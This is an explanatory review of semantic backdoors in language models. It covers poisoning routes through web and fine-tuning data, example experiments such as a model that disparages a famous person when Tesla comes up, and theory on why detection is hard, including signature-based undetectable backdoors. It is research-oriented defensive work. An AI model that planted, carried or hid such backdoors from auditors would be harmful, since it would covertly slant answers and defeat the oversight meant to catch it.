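# Semantic backdoors in language models: theory, controlled demonstrations and the lack of practical detection

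## What a semantic backdoor is

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, called the target behaviour, that a language model shows only when its input meets some condition, called the trigger. Otherwise the model acts normally. Somebody has usually trained the target behaviour into the model on purpose. In the best-known cases, the trigger is an odd word or string of characters that no ordinary user would type. A semantic backdoor has a trigger that depends on what the input means or is about, such as a politician, a company or a period of time, however the input is worded. Such a model may answer questions on wind power or tax law as well as any other model, and slant its answers only when the conversation turns to one particular person.

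This makes semantic backdoors harder to find. A mention of a well-known politician does not stand out in a collection of text the way a rare string does. Users also set off a semantic trigger without knowing it, and the output may look like an opinion rather than a malfunction.

### How a model learns, and where poison gets in

A language model continues a given text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. A training procedure sets the weights automatically. It runs a passage through the model, compares the predictions with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable.

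The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model trains on billions or trillions of examples and becomes a "base model" with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as requests paired with good answers, to adapt it to a particular use.

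If all the training examples that share some feature end the same way, training makes that ending more probable wherever the feature appears. This happens whether the pattern is a rule of grammar or one that an attacker planted. An attacker can therefore implant a backdoor by supplying or altering some of the examples, which is called poisoning. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker supplied or altered.

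The web is the most open route for planting a backdoor, since anyone can publish a page that later ends up in pre-training data. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this route on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training text in which a fixed keyword came before random gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the keyword and normal text otherwise; with 100, they did not learn this reliably. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The target behaviour was simple, and the researchers leave open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Because the keyword was a fixed string, the results do not directly apply to triggers that consist of a topic.

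Fine-tuning data offers a second route. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models whose training data shows how a behaviour becomes conditional. One part of the data pairs triggered requests with the target behaviour. A second part contains matching requests without the trigger, answered normally, and a third contains everyday instructions that preserve the model's general ability. Without the untriggered requests, fine-tuning might change the model's behaviour on all inputs, and anyone would notice. The poisoned part made up 10% of the data for most models and 1% or 5% for the rest. Hughes and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of inputs on which the target behaviour appears, with and without the trigger.

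The attacker may also be the person who builds the model. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who fine-tunes a model to favour or disparage a topic and then offers it on a sharing platform such as Hugging Face, where others download models knowing little about how they were made. This attacker doesn't have to get poisoned data past a curator and can poison any share of the training examples. One technique in the paper, virtual prompt injection, trains the model to answer questions on a chosen topic as though each question included a hidden instruction.

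### Tokens, style and meaning

A token trigger is a fixed word, phrase or character string. The simplest one in ToxScreen is "pls". One of the backdoored models refuses to explain how to artificially inflate the popularity of online content, but complies when the same request ends in "pls".

The style or grammatical structure of the input can also be a trigger. For another group of models, Hughes and colleagues rewrote the poisoned requests in Generation Z slang, so that the style became the trigger and no single word was essential. In *Rethinking Reasoning*, a survey of backdoors that target a model's reasoning, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) classify style and syntax as "implicit" triggers, and characters or sentences as "explicit" ones.

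The ToxScreen models that disparage one famous person, for example, have a semantic trigger. Such a model gives a plain explanation when asked what wind power is. But when asked what a "gigafactory" is and how Tesla relies on them, it answers that the owner repeatedly overpromised and that the factories have become symbols of his erratic management, even though the question does not contain his name.

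Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary, and they can use the same word to mean different things in related papers. Hughes and colleagues call the Tesla case "context-dependent" and reserve "semantic" for a different set of models. They trained those models on phrases such as "POTUS Joe" and then tested them on "Joe Biden", a name absent from the training data. Das and colleagues call token triggers "syntactic", while Hu and colleagues use "syntax" to mean sentence structure.

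Paraphrasing the trigger gives a rough test, because dropping the fixed string should disable a token trigger but leave a semantic one working. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a model whose training trigger was the phrase "it looks like a duck". The model gave harmful answers 17.5% of the time with that exact phrase and 23.8% of the time with "it quacks like a duck", which had not been the trigger in training. The paper presents this as strong evidence that the model learned the trigger's meaning. But the two phrases share most of their words, so the result fits a model that reacts to "like a duck" about as well as one that reacts to the idea.

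### Where the term comes from

The term originally made a slightly different distinction. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) studied federated learning, in which thousands of devices, such as phones, each improve a shared model on their own private data and send back only the changes. A central server averages the changes and by design cannot see the data behind them. The paper showed that a single malicious participant, chosen for a single round of training, could replace the shared model with one that carried a backdoor.

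"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" defines a semantic backdoor as one that makes a model produce the attacker's chosen output on unmodified digital inputs. In the paper's examples, an image classifier labels all purple cars, or all cars with a racing stripe, as birds. A word predictor, of the kind used in phone keyboards, completes certain sentences with a word the attacker chose. The paper contrasts these with "pixel-pattern" backdoors, which require someone to add a special pattern to each image before the model will misclassify it.

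Bagdasaryan and colleagues cared about the distinction for a practical reason. An attacker who can alter the image when the model is used hardly needs a backdoor, because a well-chosen alteration (an "adversarial example") can fool a clean model too. With a semantic backdoor, the attacker doesn't need to alter the input. Suppose someone wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Without a backdoor, he would have to deface hundreds of billboards, but a backdoor planted in training would work in every car that runs the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also allowed a variant in which the attacker changes the physical scene, for example by wearing a hat or glasses that only he owns, but nobody edits the image the camera takes.

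Two of these researchers generalised the idea in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020). They described a trigger as a yes-or-no test on the input, which can check for a pixel the attacker adds or a feature the input already had. The attacker's code runs as part of the training code and creates poisoned examples while the model trains, so the stored data stay clean (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021, the conference version). In one demonstration, a model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the trigger was the name of the director Ed Wood. A reviewer who mentions him activates the backdoor without any help from the attacker. Accuracy on the whole test set stayed at 91%, since few reviews mention him.

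Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) then extended the term to models that write text. In *Spinning Language Models*, they trained summarisation models to put a positive slant on any article that mentions a chosen name. They called the backdoor semantic because it works even on articles that the adversary neither wrote nor edited. They also distinguished this attack from one that makes a model mislabel an image. A photograph of a car has one correct label, but an article has many acceptable summaries, so the model can pick a flattering one that is still accurate.

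A person's name is a semantic trigger by the 2018 test, because it appears in ordinary inputs, but it may be only a token trigger by the rewording test. A model can react to the letters "Ed Wood" without having learned anything about the man. Work on language models now mostly uses the rewording test, so a result obtained with a name does not by itself show that a model can tie a behaviour to a concept.

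Image researchers use "semantic" in both the older sense and a looser one. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) divides backdoors into artificial ones and semantic ones, which exploit natural features of the input, such as green cars. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) applies "semantics-based" to triggers that an image-editing model adds to existing pictures, such as black sunglasses on a face. The edits stand in for photographs of people who really wear sunglasses, which keeps some of the original idea, but the trigger counts as semantic here because it looks plausible in the scene.

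### A formal definition and its gaps

For language models, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda via AI?*, gave a formal definition. Let M be the model and x a prompt. A trigger function T assigns each prompt a 1 if the trigger concept is present and a 0 if it is absent. Let Y be the set of target outputs, for example all answers that speak ill of a certain person. The model contains a semantic backdoor if

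P(M(x) ∈ Y | T(x) = 1) ≫ P(M(x) ∈ Y | T(x) = 0),

where the sign ≫ means "much greater than". In words, target outputs are far more likely on prompts that carry the trigger than on prompts that do not.

The definition captures the conditional character of a backdoor and makes no reference to wording, which suits semantic backdoors. However, it sets no threshold for how much the probability of the behaviour must rise. A rise from 0.5% to 45% would clearly count, and a rise from 4% to 6% probably would not, but a rise from 0.001% to 0.1% is harder to classify, because the behaviour becomes a hundred times more likely and still almost never occurs. The two probabilities also depend on the choice of prompts. If half of the questions about a politician invite criticism, a model will often criticise him even without a backdoor.

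The definition also does not require an attacker. Min and colleagues call Y the "attacker-chosen" set of responses, but they state that semantic backdoors can arise inadvertently from strong biases in the training data, and that these are difficult to distinguish from deliberate ones. On this reading, a model that learned a bias against a company from newspaper articles has a semantic backdoor.

The formula alone covers even more cases. It places no limit on T, so the presence of a rare string qualifies, and Min and colleagues list "a specific concept, phrase, or entity" as possible triggers. The target outputs also need not be wrong or harmful. A model that replies in French to questions in French satisfies the inequality, and so does one that refuses requests for help with weapons. Even a detector that measures the inequality perfectly therefore finds only behaviour that depends on a topic.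 Showing that the behaviour was planted requires further evidence, such as the training data or a record of who trained the model and how.

### What an average hides

The Ed Wood demonstration has a general lesson for testing, and some invented figures make it exact. Suppose that one prompt in 100 concerns the trigger topic. On that topic a backdoored model gives biased answers 45% of the time, and on everything else 0.5% of the time. A clean model gives them 0.5% of the time on every topic. A tester who does not know the topic sends 1,000 random prompts. About ten of them touch it and yield four or five biased answers, while the other 990 yield about five more. The overall rate comes to

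0.01 × 45% + 0.99 × 0.5% = 0.945%,

or about 0.95%, against 0.5% for the clean model.

The tester therefore expects nine or ten biased answers from the backdoored model and five from the clean one, but these counts vary by chance. A clean model will give nine or more in about 7% of such tests, and the backdoored model will give five or fewer in about 9%. Keeping false alarms to 5% and misses to 10% would take roughly 2,900 random prompts. If the topic comes up only once in 10,000 prompts, the backdoored model's overall rate of biased answers falls to 0.504%. The test then needs more than 20 million prompts, and the tester must know the clean model's rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. A model in public use may have no clean counterpart on which to measure that rate.

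If the tester knows the topic and asks twenty questions about it, they will get about nine biased answers from the backdoored model and most likely none from the clean one.

Standard benchmarks are averages of this sort. Das and colleagues assume that people who download a model may judge it by its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. A backdoor about one politician is unlikely to change that score much.

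### Levels of access and two detection tasks

What a tester can do beyond this depends on access. Black-box access is the ability to send prompts and read answers, and nothing more. Min and colleagues assume a defender in this position, who can draw several answers to the same prompt but sees no training data and none of the model's internal workings. White-box access adds the weights and the internal activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer. Anyone can have white-box access to an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for download. Where the developer offers the model only through an online interface, outsiders have black-box access. (Das and colleagues apply "white-box" to the attacker, and mean by it that he controls the training.)

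Defenders differ in what they know and what else they have besides access to the model. Hughes and colleagues assume a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no trusted clean model for comparison, no knowledge of the trigger and no certainty that a backdoor exists. The defence that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed against slanted summaries needs only black-box access, but it also requires a list of candidate triggers, which is what made the test with twenty questions easy.

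Detection covers two tasks. Model detection means deciding whether a model contains a backdoor, which an auditor wants to know before release. Input detection means deciding whether a particular input is activating a backdoor, which an operator could do with a filter in front of a running service. Neither task requires the defender to identify the trigger, and ToxScreen scores trigger recovery separately. For both tasks, a high detection rate means little without the false positive rate, which is the share of clean models or clean inputs that a detector wrongly flags.

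Researchers can measure these rates only on implanted models, which they backdoored themselves, because only then do they know the right answer. ToxScreen pairs each configuration with a clean control for this reason. When a model is in public or commercial use, outsiders don't know whether it contains a backdoor. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a US government research programme on backdoors, records that tests of models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems, and that most publicly disclosed cases were academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. It also warns against treating the absence of known hidden triggers as a guarantee of safety. The warning is fair, because the strength of a negative result depends on how well the detectors can find backdoors.

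## Theory: a trigger as an ordinary feature of the data

Many defences against poisoning look for outliers. They borrow from robust statistics, which assumes that most of the data come from a known distribution, such as a bell curve, and that an adversary supplies the rest. A defender who knows this distribution has a chance of spotting the adversary's points. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) object that almost nobody can formally describe the distribution of a large image collection. Text from the web is no easier to describe. Khaddaj and colleagues propose treating a trigger as one more feature of the data, which explains why detection is hard and suggests a way to attempt it.

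### Why a trigger looks like any other feature

In this argument, a feature is any function φ that takes an input and returns 1 or 0. For example, one feature returns 1 for photographs that show cat ears, and another returns 1 for photographs with grass. A trigger also fits this definition, as the trigger function in Min and colleagues' formula shows.

A model learns natural and planted patterns in the same way, whether the data are images or text. A red square that always comes with the label "dog" differs from cat ears labelled "cat" only in how it got into the data, which the training data don't show.

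Suppose an attacker picks a trigger that could have occurred naturally. The poisoned dataset could then also have been produced without an attack. A test that examines only the dataset must give the same result in both cases, so it either misses the attack or raises a false alarm about clean data. To do better, the test needs an additional assumption about what clean data look like or how attackers behave.

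Khaddaj and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They generated images of hats and pasted them onto varying numbers of the cat photographs. The labels stayed "cat", so anyone who inspected the training set would have found correctly labelled photographs of cats with hats. A model trained on the modified dataset was more likely to classify a picture of something else as "cat" when it contained a hat.

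This is an argument supported by examples, not a theorem. Formal proofs that detection is impossible need other tools, from hypothesis testing or cryptography. The argument also doesn't imply that every trigger is hard to spot. A red square in the same corner of hundreds of unrelated photographs looks suspicious to anyone who knows how cameras work. This judgement also relies on an assumption about clean data, but a safe one. There are fewer safe assumptions for semantic triggers, because text about a politician and text that criticises him are both ordinary.

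### Triggers that nobody planted

An attacker may not need to alter the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues could make a model trained on the unmodified ImageNet dataset answer "tennis ball" by adding a small tennis ball to a photograph of something else. They argue that the tennis ball is a backdoor by most definitions. They also cite a similar result for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, where adding antlers to other animals or objects pushes models towards "deer".

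In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) require a trigger to change the model's classification while people still classify the input as before. This answers the objection that a photograph with a tennis ball in it does show a tennis ball, so the model is partly right. They searched 56 ordinary models from the internet and found 315 such "natural" backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model assign 94% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. They attribute these weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data. However, they found the triggers by optimisation, and a computed patch is closer to a token trigger than to a trigger based on meaning. The same is true of their text example, in which adding the word "tomatoes" flipped an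 ordinary sentiment classifier's output on 90% of test reviews.

Natural backdoors make injected ones harder to detect. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that in one round of the TrojAI competition, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hardly distinguishable from injected ones, which caused many false alarms in contestants' detectors.

Everyday objects can also serve as triggers for planted backdoors. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two public image collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that often appear beside many others. They built a network for each collection, linking objects that appear in the same images, and chose well-connected objects, such as jeans, as triggers. They then changed the labels on images where the trigger appeared beside something else, without editing the images themselves. Models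 trained on the relabeled data had working backdoors.

### What existing defences assume

If every detector relies on an assumption, each is vulnerable where its assumption fails. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four assumptions behind existing defences. They discuss images, so what follows about semantic triggers is an inference from their analysis.

Several defences assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's internal activations. An attacker who knows this can design poisoned examples that blend in with clean ones. With a semantic trigger, the groups may mislead these defences even without such effort. If the trigger is a particular politician, for example, the model is likely to represent articles about that politician similarly because they share a subject. Poisoned and clean articles about the politician then fall into the same group, which differs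 from the rest of the data by topic.

Other defences make assumptions about the trigger's form, such as that it changes the input only slightly. The hat violates this assumption because it is large but looks natural. A topic has no size or position, and an attacker can express it in passages that have no phrase in common.

A defender can also assume that poisoned examples never improve a model's accuracy on clean ones, and set aside training examples that fail to help. Khaddaj and colleagues credit a defence of this kind with some of the best results against a range of attacks, but note that correctly labelled poison can get past it. Slanted text may get past it too. An article that disparages a carmaker's owner may be well written and accurate about batteries, so training on it can improve the model's writing and its knowledge of batteries.

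The remaining assumption is that each feature a model needs appears in more clean examples than the attacker can alter. If so, the defender can train the model to ignore any pattern that rests on only a few examples, and can guarantee that no attack below a certain size will work. Khaddaj and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, because many features that matter for accuracy are rare. Language models have to answer questions about people, places and products that few documents mention. A model that ignored small groups of documents would lose that knowledge along with the poison.

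### Treating the strongest feature as the backdoor

Khaddaj and colleagues suggest assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They make "strongest" precise in three steps.

The *support* of a feature φ is the set of training examples on which φ equals 1. The support of a trigger contains all the poisoned examples, plus any clean examples that contain the trigger.

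The *output function* g_φ(k) describes how well a model handles the feature after training on k examples of it. To estimate it, one could train many models on random subsets of the training set and keep those whose subset contains exactly k examples with the feature. One would then test each model on examples with the feature that it did not train on, and average the results. In the experiments, each result is a margin, which is the score the model gives the example's label minus the highest score it gives any other label. A poisoned example's label is the one the attacker chose.

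The *k-strength* is the gain from one more example:

s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k).

If the average margin is 1.0 after ten examples and 1.3 after eleven, the feature's strength at k = 10 is 0.3. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because each new picture helps the model a good deal with that breed, while grass is a weak feature.

The assumption is that, at one chosen value of k, usually half the size of the support, the trigger is stronger by some fixed amount than every other feature with equally large support. Khaddaj and colleagues justify this from the attack's success. Without poison the model fails on triggered inputs, so g_φ(0) is low, and after a successful attack g_φ is high at full support, so the curve must climb somewhere in between. They add that if another feature were stronger, it would make a more effective backdoor, and a defender would have no reason to single out the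 weaker one. The detector therefore looks for the feature with the most control over the model's output, whether or not anyone planted it.

The justification shows only that the curve climbs somewhere, but the assumption requires it to climb at the chosen k. This gap turned up in practice. Khaddaj and colleagues mounted eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 small networks for each, most of them on random halves of the data. From these they fitted a "datamodel", a linear formula that predicts a network's output from the list of examples it trained on, and used it to estimate strength. They then checked whether the images they had poisoned scored highest. Seven attacks reached 97% or more on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

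The eighth reached only 61%. The attacker had altered 5% of the images, so a random half of the data already held so many altered images that one more made no difference. The measured strength was therefore about zero, although the backdoor worked very well. Training on random 30% portions raised the 61% to 99%, but a defender who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned would not know how large a portion to use.

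### How much room a backdoor needs

Whether a model can hold a backdoor depends on what it can represent. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, study this for two-class classification. A true rule h* labels the inputs, and the learner has a fixed set H of candidate rules, from which it picks one that makes no errors on the training data. The attacker chooses an alteration that leaves the correct label unchanged, such as adding an odd symbol to an email, applies it to examples of one class, and adds the altered examples to the training data under the other class's label. The attack succeeds if the learned rule is right on ordinary inputs and wrong on nearly all altered ones.

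Their central quantity is *memorization capacity*. It is the largest number k for which there are k separate, non-empty groups of inputs such that, for every way of assigning the two labels to the groups, H contains a rule that gives each group its assigned label and still agrees with h* on ordinary inputs with probability 1. The capacity measures how many arbitrary extra facts a rule can memorize without any error showing up on ordinary inputs.

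Suppose a spam filter records whether each email contains sales talk and whether it contains a rare symbol. Any email with sales talk is spam, and no ordinary email contains the symbol. If the only rule in H is "sales talk means spam", the capacity is zero. If H also contains the rule "sales talk without the symbol means spam", the two rules agree on every ordinary email and disagree only on sales talk with the symbol. Those emails can take either label, so the capacity is one. An attacker who teaches the filter the second rule can get spam through by adding the symbol.

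A linear classifier can also be changed on unusual inputs without changing its answers on ordinary ones. Suppose that every ordinary input is a pair (x, z) with z = 0, where x lies between 1 and 3 for the positive class and between −3 and −1 for the negative class. The true rule is the sign of x. The rule "sign of x + 4z" gives the same answers on ordinary inputs because z is zero. If an attacker sets z to 1, the total is at least −3 + 4 = 1, so the rule classifies every negative input as positive. Manoj and Blum prove that linear classifiers in d dimensions have a capacity of at least d − s when ordinary data occupy only s of them. In this example, that bound is 2 − 1 = 1.

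A capacity of at least one is enough for a backdoor if the attacker's alterations can reach the group. H then contains a rule that fits both the clean and the poisoned data perfectly. Given enough poisoned examples, any rule that fits them all will almost certainly misclassify nearly all altered inputs. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the complexity of H and the attacker's desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data, so the poisoning rate can be tiny. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) studies the extreme case of a single poisoned example.

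Non-zero capacity is also necessary. Suppose an attack succeeds. If altered inputs made up any positive share of ordinary data, the learned rule would make errors on that share, and a learner with enough clean data would have rejected it. The altered inputs must therefore have probability zero. The true rule and the learned rule both belong to H and give these inputs opposite labels. The inputs therefore form a group that can take either label, so the capacity is at least one.

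Semantic triggers by definition occur in ordinary inputs, so they have a positive probability. Taken literally, the theorem therefore rules out a flawless semantic backdoor, because some ordinary inputs would get the wrong label. But an attacker doesn't need a flawless one. If the trigger is a topic that comes up in one prompt out of 10,000, the backdoor lowers the model's accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. With generated text it may not lower accuracy at all, since a slanted answer can still be acceptable. These are inferences from a theory of two-class problems, and Manoj and Blum note that the learning theory they use does not explain how neural networks generalise.

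They also prove that a defender who knows every alteration the attacker might use can detect the attack if the data contain enough poison. The defender looks for a rule that classifies the training examples correctly under all of those alterations, and with enough poison no such rule exists. But this again relies on an assumption about the attacker, and when the trigger is a topic, nobody can list every way of bringing it up.

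### From images to text

The strength experiments used artificial marks as triggers, such as a small black square in the corner, so practically every image with the mark was poisoned. When the trigger is a topic, such as a politician, a large text collection may contain thousands of clean documents about it and a few hundred from the attacker. Even the work on everyday objects largely avoids this complication. When a pencil is the trigger, Wenger and colleagues choose pictures without a pencil as their clean examples of desks and notebooks, and mislabel the pictures that contain one.

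The closest test on text comes from He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*. They measured how unevenly each word or grammatical structure is spread over the labels of a classification dataset:

z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n).

Here n is the number of examples with the feature, p̂ is the share of them that carry a given label, and p is the share expected if the feature were unrelated to the label. The attackers in this study altered 20% of the training examples in each of four datasets. Their triggers were rare words, an inserted sentence and an unusual sentence structure; none was a topic. These triggers scored far outside the range of most ordinary features. Discarding every example that contained a word with an extreme score removed nearly all the poisoned examples in all but one case, but sometimes also removed about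 a quarter of the clean data.

The formula shows how the score falls when innocent examples also contain the trigger. If two labels are equally common and an attacker adds 1,000 examples that contain the trigger and all have the same label, z is about 32 when no other example contains it. With 9,000 innocent examples that contain the trigger, divided evenly between the labels, z falls to 10, and with 99,000 it falls to about 3. Ordinary words such as "dull" also appear much more often with one label in film reviews, so a score of 3, or even 10, might not attract attention.

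The same dilution could weaken k-strength. Suppose a tenth of the support is poisoned, each poisoned example helps the model reproduce the others, and unpoisoned examples have no effect either way. An example added at random from the support and an example chosen at random for testing each have a one in ten chance of being poisoned, so the average strength drops to about 1% of what it would be without the unpoisoned examples. This follows from the definition under these simple assumptions, but Khaddaj and colleagues did not test it.

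Their search method may partly avoid the problem, because it looks for groups of examples without having to identify the feature they share. The attacker's articles form a group even without the honest articles on the same topic, and that group might still stand out. But small honest groups whose members also reinforce one another, such as articles about a rare disease, might stand out too. We can't tell from the CIFAR-10 results which effect is larger, because almost no clean images contained the triggers.

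Clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction, the trained model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. They propose that the model cannot distinguish the effect of the name from the effect of the task using the poisoned lists alone, and that the clean lists provide the contrast it needs.

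Those clean lists did not contain the trigger, whereas genuine documents about a trigger topic contain it without the target behaviour and would presumably teach the model not to associate the two. The experiment therefore does not refute the dilution argument, but it does show that a feature's strength depends on the rest of the training data. A filter that checks a batch of documents in isolation can therefore miss poison that works only when mixed with other data.

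The computation required is another obstacle to using k-strength on language models. Each CIFAR-10 network took about 40 seconds to train, and training 100,000 of them kept 16 graphics processors busy for roughly a day. Nobody could pre-train a large language model that many times. Other methods need only one trained model to estimate how much each training example affected a particular answer. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that one family of these methods finds poisoned instructions well when there is a single trigger, but much less well as the number of trigger types grows. A topic with many wordings may resemble the case with many triggers. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) obtained nearly perfect precision with a method based on the model's internal representations, for a trigger consisting of the letters "TY". Both studies started from a prompt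 that had already set off the backdoor. A defender who does not know the trigger would first have to find such a prompt.

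## Theory: when detection is provably impossible

The argument that every detector needs an assumption about the data or the attacker has a formal version. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no detector can guarantee success against every attacker unless it has an unrealistic amount of training data. Other researchers have used cryptography to construct backdoors that nobody can detect in a realistic amount of computing time. These proofs are sound under their stated conditions, but none of them uses a topic as the trigger.

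### A detector's risk

Pichler and colleagues consider a developer who collects N training examples, drawn independently from a clean distribution P₀. With probability 1/2, an attacker interferes, replacing each example with probability γ by a draw from a different distribution P_b. The developer trains a model on the resulting data, and a detector has to guess whether the attacker interfered. The detector's *risk* is the probability that it guesses wrong, which is 0 for a perfect detector and 1/2 for blind guessing.

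A detector achieves error level α only if its risk is at most α for every allowed pair of distributions P₀ and P_b, so it fails if even one allowed attack raises its risk above α.

No test can separate clean data from an attacker's data if their distributions are nearly identical, so Pichler and colleagues allow only pairs of distributions whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. With β = 0.01, some set of examples must be at least 99 percentage points more likely under the attacker's distribution than under the clean one. This rule favours the detector, because if the attacker replaced all the data, somebody who knew both distributions could look at a single example and guess which one it came from correctly at least 99.5% of the time.

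The paper considers four types of detector, each with more information than the one before. Type 0 has the trained model and some clean examples, much like a real auditor. Type 1 has the training data instead of the model. Type 2 has the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly. Type 3 also knows the attacker's distribution, so it can work out which of the two distributions makes the data more probable. A better-informed detector can imitate a less informed one, so a proof that Type 2 fails also applies to an auditor who has only the model.

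### Guessing on an infinite alphabet

Theorem 1 of the paper proves that if the set of possible training examples, called the alphabet, is infinite, a detector that knows the clean distribution but not the attacker's cannot guarantee a risk below 1/2. Any such detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and attack.

In the proof, there are K possible examples, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks a random list of βK examples and draws the poison only from that list. To anyone who doesn't know the list, each poisoned example looks like any other random example. Only repetition can reveal the attack, because draws from a shorter list produce duplicates sooner. As in the birthday problem, duplicates become likely once the number of draws approaches the square root of the list's length. With infinitely many possible examples, the attacker can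 make the list long enough that duplicates are unlikely in a dataset of any size.

For a finite alphabet with |X| possible examples, the same reasoning gives a minimum size for the training set:

N ≥ (ln 2α)/2 + √[(ln 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1) · ln(1/(2α))].

Take texts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The alphabet has 50,000²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁹³, possible texts. With β = 0.01, the product β|X| is about 9.5 × 10⁹¹. If the detector may be wrong one time in ten, α is 0.1 and ln(1/(2α)) is ln 5, or about 1.61. The other terms are negligible, so

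N ≥ √(9.5 × 10⁹¹ × 1.61) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁴⁶.

The bound doesn't depend on the share of the data that the attacker replaces or on how many extra clean examples the defender collects. Pichler and colleagues calculate similar bounds for well-known datasets, with β = 0.001. The minimum is about 10³⁶⁹⁷ examples (a trillion is 10¹²) for the small pictures in CIFAR-10, but only about ten for Iris, a small table of flower measurements.

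The figure of 10⁴⁶ is a worst case over all distributions. The proof uses a distribution in which every sequence of 20 tokens is equally likely, so almost all clean texts are gibberish. Real text has grammar, facts and recurring subjects, and a defender can use these regularities. The proof also requires only that the attacker's examples come from a different distribution, not that a model trained on them misbehaves. Random token sequences would probably not teach a model to disparage a politician, for example.

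Pichler and colleagues give a small example of a working attack. Their detector takes one measurement of each data point and tests whether the results have the expected distribution. The attacker, who knows which measurement is used, mislabels points and moves them so that the measurement stays the same. Poisoning about half of 150 examples shifted the classifier's decision boundary, but the test did not detect the poisoning (p = 0.24). A different measurement might have exposed the attack, but the attacker could then have adapted to that one.

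The paper also proves a positive result for small alphabets. A detector that knows the clean distribution can succeed if

α > 2|X| · exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)²/|X|²).

For an alphabet of ten and a poisoning rate of 1%, with α and β as in the text example, about 2.7 million examples are enough. A defender might therefore sort texts into a few categories and compare their frequencies with those in clean data. This works only if the categories separate poisoned texts from clean ones, and choosing such categories requires some idea of what the attacker did. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must rely on assumptions about the attacker or the data, but they do not rule out detection in specific settings and point out that some published detectors work.

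### Backdoors with a secret key

With more data, the defender would eventually defeat the attacker with the secret list. Cryptographic backdoors rely instead on the defender's limited computing time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can tell any customer how to get a loan approved by slightly changing the application, for example the last digits of the requested amount.

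Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size. The backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if this holds for algorithms that can only query the model, and *white-box undetectable* if it holds even for algorithms that have the weights. The white-box guarantee is stronger because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, anyone with the weights can also run every test that needs only queries.

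Their black-box construction uses digital signatures. Anyone can check a signature with a public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key used for signing. The attacker modifies an ordinary classifier to check whether one part of each input is a valid signature of another part. If it is, the modified classifier returns the output the attacker wants. Otherwise it answers as usual.

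An auditor who tests this model would have to forge a signature to see anything unusual. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even somebody who reads the weights cannot find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. They may notice the signature check, however, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it. Seeing examples of triggered inputs doesn't help anyone produce new ones. Further training may not remove the backdoor either, because the attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged.

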